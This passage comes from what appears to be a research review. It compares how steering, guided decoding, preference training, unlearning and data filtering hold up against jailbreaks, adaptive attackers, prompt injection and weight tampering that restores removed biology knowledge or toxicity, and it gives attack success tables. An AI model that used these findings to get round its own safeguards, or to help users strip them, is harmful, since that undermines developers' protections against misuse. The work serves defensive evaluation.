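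AlphaSteer, a newer steering method, is more competitive with TERM than most of the methods in the table. On the six attacks with available results, it did worse than TERM on Llama, slightly better on Qwen and much better on Gemma, where 0.7% of attacks succeeded compared with 10.8% for TERM. But on Gemma it also refused 20.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, while TERM refused 5.2%.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on general concepts

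Neither trial included the simplest alternative, an instruction telling the model how to behave. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did test this, but for general concepts. They gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B ordinary instructions and tried to work one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the benchmark's three ratings, each from 0 to 2:

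score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept in broken sentences.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
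| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than in the trial with DPO. With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the strength increased. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, but their directions were among the worst for steering. On harmful requests, a probe also helped block answers, but steering with its direction didn't work.

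Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. They suspected that many features had the wrong labels, so that a feature called "baseball" might not make a model write about baseball. They relabeled features on Gemma 2 9B using the topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With these labels, features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But the LoRA score came from different concepts, and the new labels were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and stayed ahead. They also found answers that the AxBench judge had marked 0 for the concept even though they were clearly about it.

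Flow-based steering has since outscored prompting on AxBench. Jin and colleagues report 1.113 for FLAS on Gemma 2 9B and about 1.07 for prompting. But the version of FLAS adapted for safety came second to DPO by a wide margin in the trial on harmful requests, so a high AxBench score is a poor predictor of protection against attacks.

In AxBench, the concept should appear in every answer, whereas a safe model has to refuse some requests and answer others that look similar. AxBench therefore has no equivalent of over-refusal. Its users also don't try to keep the concept out of the answer, but an attacker tries to override the developer's instructions and can do so in the same prompt, so prompting's lead may not carry over to safety tests. The loss of instruction-following under strong steering is more likely to carry over, because it occurs with harmless requests.

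### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these trials tests decoding-time guidance and training on the same jailbreaks, so none compares all three kinds of method. DPO is the only training method in the safety trials, which do not include unlearning or representation rerouting. They also do not include GeDi, DExperts, SASA or the value filter, which use trained models to judge or contrast tokens. No trial added steering or guided decoding to a DPO-trained model, although a developer could easily do so. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) is typical of the narrower comparisons. It tests fixed steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and steering triggered by a probe, but no decoding-time or training method.

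The trials also used the same attacks against every defense. *CounterSteer* (2026) suggests what a more determined attacker might achieve. It studies a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacker tried 24 ways of framing each hidden instruction and kept the best. This broke two published defenses that don't change the model's weights, one in all 18 cases and the other in 17. It broke SecAlign, a preference-trained defense, in at most one case. But SecAlign's training had included the same kinds of framing, so it might do worse against new ones.

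Results from separate trials can't supply the missing comparisons. Both safety trials tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the AIM template, but they used different harmful requests and judges. Without an added defense, AIM succeeded 16.6% of the time in Guan and colleagues' trial and 43% of the time in Dang and colleagues' figures. DPO reduced AIM's success to zero in one trial, and ROSE and AdaSteer did the same in the other, but these zeros don't show that the three methods are equally good.

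## Stress tests of steering and training under adversarial prompts

Steering a model to be more helpful, or just to write in a particular format, can make it much easier to jailbreak, even when ordinary tests show little harm. Training resisted attacks well in one demanding trial, but other trained defenses that had looked almost perfect failed nearly every time once attackers adapted to them. Decoding-time guidance has hardly been tested against such attackers.

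### Steering toward compliance

Guan and colleagues steered models toward refusing harmful requests, as did Dang and colleagues. Developers also steer models in the opposite direction to reduce over-refusal. A jailbreak test of that steering measures whether it makes the model more vulnerable, so a bad result doesn't show that steering toward refusal would fail too.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would keep refusing them. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with 25 published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the range of safety scores across the five methods, as measured by the classifier Llama Guard 2, where 1 is best.

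| Model | Plain requests, before → after | With jailbreaks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

Every method made every model easier to jailbreak, though the models mostly stayed safe on plain requests. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K didn't change significantly, except with one method that badly damaged Qwen's performance. The models did answer more of the harmless requests they had been refusing. On one test set, Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 84% of harmless requests, and the methods raised that by 4 to 10 percentage points.

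Goyal and Daumé attribute the result to how a jailbreak changes the activations. In layer 20 of Qwen, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 4 on a harmfulness direction. Plain harmful requests score 10, while harmless requests that look harmful and disguised harmful requests both score 5. Subtracting 2 from every score makes the model answer the harmless requests and still refuse the plain harmful ones, which now score 8. But the model also answers the disguised ones, and no shift along this direction could separate them from the harmless requests.

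The activation evidence is a two-dimensional summary of one layer in one model, so it only suggests this explanation. The explanation also fits their finding that the methods that reduced over-refusal most broadly lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. The tuning may also have contributed, because they chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests that look harmful and compliance with plainly harmful ones, without penalizing weakness to jailbreaks. They didn't compare steering with fine-tuning to reduce over-refusal, which might also weaken resistance to jailbreaks.

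### Steering for unrelated goals

A steering vector can weaken refusals even if it was made for another purpose. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make two vectors, one to increase compliance with harmless instructions and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 61% to 74%.

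The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compliance steering raised the share of requests that succeeded from 2% to 38.5%. This harm far outweighs the benefit, a drop in refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to zero. The JSON vector raised harmful compliance on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues also ran automated attacks that revise a request after seeing the steered model's response. The strongest, CoP, succeeded on 77% of requests to the original Llama-2, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. They call steering a "force multiplier" for attacks, but the JSON vector added nearly the same number of percentage points with CoP as without it. However, CoP failed on only 23% of requests to the original model, and JSON steering about halved that share. Two other attacks also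 succeeded more often against the steered models, but each was tested on only 50 requests, and JSON steering added two or three successes.

Part of the explanation may be that steering changed the model's probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer. Starting with a bracket keeps the model from opening with an apology, and once it has begun to answer, it tends to continue. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved many harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones in a two-dimensional map of activations, but this is weaker evidence because such maps distort distances.

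As a possible remedy, they included harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. In early tests, this version of the vector was safer than the original, both on direct requests and under adaptive attack. But Goyal and Daumé's training data also included harmful requests, and their models still became easier to jailbreak, so the remedy is probably only partial.

Steering can also make a model safer by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward or away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to coordinate with other AI systems. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two fixed jailbreak templates. Without a template, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. In one exception, steering Qwen2.5-14B toward "self-awareness"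 raised its compliance with plain requests from 4% to 42%. With a template, increases often exceeded 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made attacks easier, while steering toward coordination with AI made them harder. The trait's name predicted the effect poorly. A better predictor was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. In five of the six models, this similarity had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on attack success under one template. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed almost no correlation.

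Since a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts the damage well, an easy repair is to project that direction out of the vector before using it. This typically reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen2.5-14B with one template, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction and that later layers restore some of what the repair removed.

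Steering vectors that accidentally protect a model can also make it refuse harmless requests. On the Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction sharply increased these refusals, so some of the apparent gain in safety was just a greater tendency to refuse.

### Side effects across many behaviors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering for one behavior changes others. They applied five methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, aiming to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal. Across 18 datasets, they measured the side effects as

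entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on datasets outside the target)

If accuracy on four other datasets changed by 0.10, −0.02, 0 and 0.06, entanglement would be about 0.06. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from canceling out, but the result doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

Steering barely affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2%. It changed social behaviors such as sycophancy far more, making them worse by up to 76% in one case. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. It also left Llama partly jailbroken, even when a gate like the one in CAST limited when steering was applied, though gating reduced side effects in many other cases. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would miss most of these changes.

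For refusal, Siu and colleagues steered models only toward compliance. They left out steering toward refusal partly because adding the refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything, but AdaSteer avoided this by adjusting the steering strength for each prompt. Their other reason was that the models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left little to improve. But those were plain requests, and compliance with them is weak evidence of how much room for improvement there is under jailbreaks. *SteeringSafety* is therefore good evidence about side effects, but it doesn't test steering as a defense.

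### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

Most tests of defenses use a fixed set of attacks, usually prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train on those prompts or similar ones, and the resulting defense may block every attack in the set but no new ones. A real attacker adjusts to the model's responses and needs to succeed only once. Researchers imitate this with adaptive tests, in which they design or train the attack against the specific defense.

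In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses with large computing budgets. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but most now failed over 90% of the time. Circuit breaking, the representation rerouting method of Zou and colleagues, failed on every HarmBench request tested. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Meta SecAlign is a successor to SecAlign, the preference-trained defense that held up well against the 24 framings in *CounterSteer*.

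A defense that withstands one automated attack may still fail against human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the team's search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

These results can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. They also deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires. A defense that experts can break with a day of computing may still stop casual misuse.

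### Consistency training against an attacker that learns

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version of the same request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. The two prompts typically share only about six tokens at the end, which close the user's message and open the model's turn. The loss is

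ACT loss = average over pairs of the sum of |h_new(disguised) − h_base(plain)|², over all layers and shared tokens

Unlike RMU and rerouting, ACT pulls the activations for a disguised request toward the base model's activations for the plain version. Nobody needs to write refusals, but the method depends on the base model refusing the plain request.

The alternative, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the output. It trains the model to respond to the disguised request with the text, including the reasoning, that the base model wrote for the plain request. Both methods used the same pairs, about 100 per model, plus 100 harmless instructions to preserve ordinary behavior.

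Shah and colleagues first tested the models with fixed jailbreaks. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using reinforcement learning on a judge's scores of the model's answers. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and one success was enough to count that request as broken. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Fixed: no defense | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Trained: no defense | Trained: ACT | Trained: BCT |
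|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 4% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 2% | 51% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% | 11% | 14% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

ACT did at least as well as BCT on every model against the trained attacker. On Gemma, the two looked nearly equal under fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded on 57% of requests against the BCT model and 33% against the ACT model. The 0% success rates are impressive over 40 attempts per request, since even an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would break about a third of the requests.

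The attacker was far from the strongest possible, though. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it did worse in 40 attempts than the fixed prompts, so it must have missed attacks that already existed. It also did better on requests it had practiced on, succeeding on 67% of the 15 practice requests and 6% of the 85 others on Phi-4 with BCT. Someone who wanted one particular answer could practice on that request, so the overall success rate of 15% may understate the risk.

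ACT reduced general ability more than BCT did, lowering MMLU scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for BCT. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, which is a likely side effect of training a model to recognize disguised harmful requests.

The same two methods did much worse against prompt injection. With fixed attacks on Qwen3-8B, injections succeeded 0.7% of the time against ACT and 2.5% against BCT on one benchmark. A trained attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59% of examples against ACT and 94% against BCT. On Gemma, it broke both defenses on over 95% of examples. Fixed attacks can even favor the defense that is weaker against a trained attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded less often against BCT than ACT (28% versus 39%), but the trained attacker succeeded more often against BCT (57% versus 37%). The eight attempts account for some of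 these increases, since the fixed test reported an average over single attempts.

Shah and colleagues also derived a steering vector from ACT by averaging the changes it had made to the activations. They then added this vector to the activations of the undefended Qwen3-8B. At the highest strength, the model refused almost all the fixed jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, it refused almost no harmless prompts but stopped fewer jailbreaks. This test of steering toward refusal is more encouraging than the warning about blanket refusal in *SteeringSafety* would suggest. However, the result was clear only on the two Qwen models, and the steered models were not tested against a trained attacker.

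### Testing whole systems

A deployed system may combine a trained model with steering, guided decoding and separate filters, so testing one part reveals little about the whole. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that can test such combinations because it only needs to send prompts and read responses. For version 1.0, MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models rather than complete systems with added safeguards.

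The benchmark includes each of 264 harmful requests both as written and in jailbreak form. The jailbreak versions raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. The increase was largest for the kinds of harmful requests that models usually refused when asked plainly. The rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime and from 3.7% to 17.9% for indiscriminate weapons, so a low rate on plain requests does not show that a model is safe under attack.

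Three large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or whether the automated judge misread their answers.

The judge's errors are a serious problem. On responses that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the whole benchmark, about twice the share it actually flagged under attack. The labeled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than most of the others, so these error rates can't be used to correct the results.

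MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, which removes one reason fixed attacks overstate robustness. But each attack is still a single prompt prepared in advance and not adapted to the model's responses, so the benchmark probably understates what a persistent attacker could do.

### The missing tests of guided decoding

Researchers have mostly tested decoding-time defenses against previously published attacks. *SafeDecoding* (2024), which guides a model with a safety-tuned expert model, reported that four such attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time on Vicuna and Llama 2, and 2% to 18% of the time on Guanaco. Many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had similar attack success rates in their original evaluations, but none of the 12 used decoding-time guidance or activation steering.

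The closest evidence on how guided decoding would withstand attack comes from tests of four detectors, which, like the discriminators in guided decoding, are classifiers that judge text. A search attack evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. However, these detectors were built to detect prompt injections, and the attacker could see their confidence scores, which a provider could hide. Guided decoding also checks the answer as the model writes it, so an attacker would have to mislead the discriminator throughout the response.

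## Recovery experiments: whether the capability is still there

No recovery experiment is necessary for decoding-time guidance or activation steering, because anyone who has the weights can run the base model without either method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users of a published model can also disable refusals and outside monitoring.

This matters much less when users can only send prompts, since they can't switch these controls off. They can still look for a prompt that gets past the controls, and a successful one may reveal anything the base model knows. If the knowledge were gone from the weights, even a perfect jailbreak couldn't extract it.

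Training-time control could remove the capability because it changes the weights. So far, methods applied to a finished model have mostly suppressed the capability instead. Filtering the data before training comes closer to removing it, at least for knowledge.

### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tried to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. Then they attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two altered its internal vectors, one pruned its weights, and three trained it further, one of them only on Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work for any question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

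The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for the best version from each method. The "share restored" is the fraction of the lost accuracy that the best tampering attack recovered. The conversation score is the result on MT-Bench, a test of long answers, rescaled to 0–1.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share restored | Conversation score | Unlearning score |
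|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | all | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
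| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting looked like the best method before the tampering attacks. It lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01. The conversation score makes up half of the general ability measure, and two multiple-choice tests make up the rest. The unlearning score is the drop in WMDP accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the distance from the original accuracy to guessing, or (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. The best prompt attack raised WMDP accuracy only to 0.28, but tampering raised it to 0.66, so rerouting had left most of the knowledge in the model.

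TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, resisted tampering best, but the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 and it struggled to write fluently. No developer would accept that loss. TAR's training probably did make the knowledge harder to recover, because incoherence alone did not prevent recovery with another method. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, left the model just as incoherent, but tampering still restored 93% of the lost accuracy.

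Some of the attacks trained the models on biology papers, but the models probably didn't learn the subject afresh from them, because they recovered too quickly. A single step of fine-tuning, which can't teach much biology, raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning undid every method that had preserved general ability.

A more serious concern is that the scores may have risen through better test-taking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gives an accuracy of 0.46 on the same benchmark, so TAR's rise to 0.36 might involve no recovered biology knowledge. Better guessing is less likely to explain all of the gains for RMU, which reached 0.57, and rerouting, which reached 0.66, but it may account for part of them.

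### What tampering reveals about closed models

Che and colleagues argue that a provider should run these tests even if nobody outside can modify the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack it had kept secret from the researchers building the defenses, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might extract.

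The five exceptions show that this is only an estimate. All 65 models also came from the same original model, so other families may behave differently. Within this group, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. This suggests that several attacks exploit the same weaknesses, so a developer might learn a good deal about one attack by testing another.

### Harmful compliance after tampering

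Refusal training is no more durable than unlearning. Che and colleagues also tested eight released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to refuse harmful requests, and tampering worked on all of them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites other work concluding that unlearning and safety fine-tuning are about equally easy to undo because both mostly hide knowledge.

In a larger test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. These included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended by circuit breaking, TAR and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model while an adversary disturbs its activations. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT.

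Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost much of their ability to help. The high StrongREJECT scores therefore come from models that remained broadly capable, though they don't prove that the instructions these models gave would work.

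They also tuned each attack to each model, which earlier evaluations often hadn't done. This may explain why developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while a review cited by Hossain and colleagues put the best independently tested result at several hundred. A developer's own figure for tamper resistance is weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the defense.

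### Toxic language after relearning

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether toxic language also comes back. They applied REPO, which makes toxic and harmless text look alike in the last layer, to GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B, and compared it with NPO, DPO, RMU and circuit breaking. They then tried to restore the toxicity in four ways: training further on a few toxic examples, training further on harmless examples, using adversarial prompts optimized with the original model as a guide, and editing the activations to cancel the average change made by detoxification.

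The table gives average toxicity on challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Before detoxification it was 0.513 for GPT-2 and 0.486 for Gemma.

| Model and test | REPO | NPO | DPO | RMU | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before attack | 0.206 | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| GPT-2, toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.377 | 0.357 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| GPT-2, harmless examples | 0.207 | 0.245 | 0.237 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
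| GPT-2, adversarial prompts | 0.208 | 0.347 | 0.660 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| GPT-2, activation edit | 0.308 | 0.335 | 0.315 | 0.525 | 0.335 |
| Gemma, before attack | 0.215 | 0.439 | 0.244 | 0.356 | 0.412 |
| Gemma, toxic examples | 0.257 | 0.461 | 0.304 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Gemma, harmless examples | 0.216 | 0.453 | 0.304 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
| Gemma, adversarial prompts | 0.217 | 0.472 | 0.269 | 0.358 | 0.428 |
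| Gemma, activation edit | 0.217 | 0.442 | 0.248 | 0.357 | 0.415 |

Training GPT-2 on toxic examples brought back 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO, 52% for NPO and 67% for RMU. The same training made the circuit-breaking model more toxic than the original GPT-2. REPO's advantage was largest under adversarial prompts, which barely affected the REPO model but raised the DPO model's toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660.

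The activation edit was more successful, raising GPT-2's toxicity after REPO from 0.206 to 0.308, almost the level that the DPO model reached. Part of REPO's effect on GPT-2 was therefore a shift that an attacker could cancel. On Gemma, the same edit had almost no effect for any method.

The Gemma results are harder to interpret because some methods had removed little toxicity before the attacks. Circuit breaking had lowered the score only from 0.486 to 0.412, so its stability under attack is little evidence of durability. NPO had lowered it even less. On a second test, with prompts like those in the training pairs, NPO had made Gemma more toxic, raising the score from 0.208 to 0.247. DPO was the only alternative that had removed nearly as much toxicity as REPO, and it withstood adversarial prompts much better on Gemma than on GPT-2.

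Harmless training changed toxicity by less than 0.02 in every case except DPO on Gemma, where toxicity rose from 0.244 to 0.304. But toxic training gave the same 0.304, and the two also match on the second test, at 0.169. A copying error in the original table would explain these matches, so the Gemma result is weak evidence that harmless training undoes DPO. Guan and colleagues' results on harmful requests are much better evidence for that.

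REPO's durability didn't require a loss of knowledge, since all five methods left Gemma's MMLU score within one percentage point of the original 41.8%. However, the models were small and had no instruction or safety training, and an automated classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity. The experiments also didn't include a model that had never read toxic text, so some of the apparent recovery may have been new learning.

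The attack tests left out both steering and decoding-time guidance, although the initial comparison included a steering method. The omission hardly matters for relearning, but running the adversarial prompts against all three kinds of control could have given a direct comparison.

### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the unwanted text out of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used a classifier in the final phase to keep documents that were harmless despite the terms, and removed 5% of that phase's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training,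 and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

Two changes to the WMDP test were meant to limit the benefit of guessing. One version dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtered models performed at about chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking applied to an ordinary model suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did, so filtering had no obvious advantage before tampering.

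The filtered models substantially resisted further training on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the defenses applied after training could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge.

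This experiment also includes a control that most relearning studies lack. The filtered model has to learn the subject largely from scratch, so its progress shows roughly how fast fine-tuning can teach it. The circuit-broken model had the same design and went through the same attack but recovered far sooner, so it was probably regaining old knowledge rather than learning it for the first time.

Three hundred million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It is unknown how much data a real attacker would need.

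The models were also fairly weak. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half the standard WMDP questions correctly, and none had instruction training. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on scale, though from models that learn protein sequences rather than facts from text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at modeling viral proteins but not others, and the effect was larger in bigger models.

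### Where filtering doesn't help

A model can use information it never learned if it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract. But no defense withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

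How dangerous this is depends on how much the model helps, since a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. But finding and understanding the paper may be the difficult part, and human experts search the web more effectively than novices. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers haven't directly tested whether large models that know a subject also search more effectively than those that don't. A provider that keeps the weights private could make use of the weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive material while everyone else uses a model that doesn't know it.

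Filtering also seems to do little against toxic language or harmful compliance. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with several bad examples could also make them misbehave.

One proposed explanation is that a fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, while a tendency to insult people or obey harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it seems plausible because a model needs only common words and a general idea of hostility to write a threat, and no filter can remove those without ruining the model.

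O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach filtered models false biology by training them on rewritten versions of the removed papers, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. This training often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Making unlearning last

Filtering the training data can't help a developer who discovers a problem after training, since retraining from scratch is expensive. Several recent methods are therefore designed to make unlearning harder to reverse.

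Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why it usually reverses so easily. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, which many texts share, so training on some of the forgotten material restores them for the rest as well. In a simplified analysis, the share of a change that relearning reverses is

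share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k × variance × steps)

where k is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) leaves the dominant directions out when it computes the unlearning loss. The researchers combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes similar directions from the weight updates. The base method in the table, MLP Breaking, works on the feed-forward blocks in much the same way as rerouting. To test recovery, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a whole set of questions, retrained it on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the rest. The remaining questions shared little information with that 80%, so retraining couldn't succeed by directly teaching the test answers.

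| Method | Biology, before → after relearning | Cybersecurity, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| With MCU only | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| With CIR only | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

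The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. With both additions to MLP Breaking, accuracy stayed close to chance after relearning, and MMLU fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the drop in relearned accuracy came from CIR. On its own, MCU lowered relearned biology accuracy by little more than a point, so it is best understood as an improvement to the older method.

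The analysis also implies that a much longer attack would reverse changes along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen reliably, because the updates along those directions differ from text to text and tend to cancel out. They focused on relearning and did not test whether jailbreaks or storing the weights at lower precision would bring the knowledge back.

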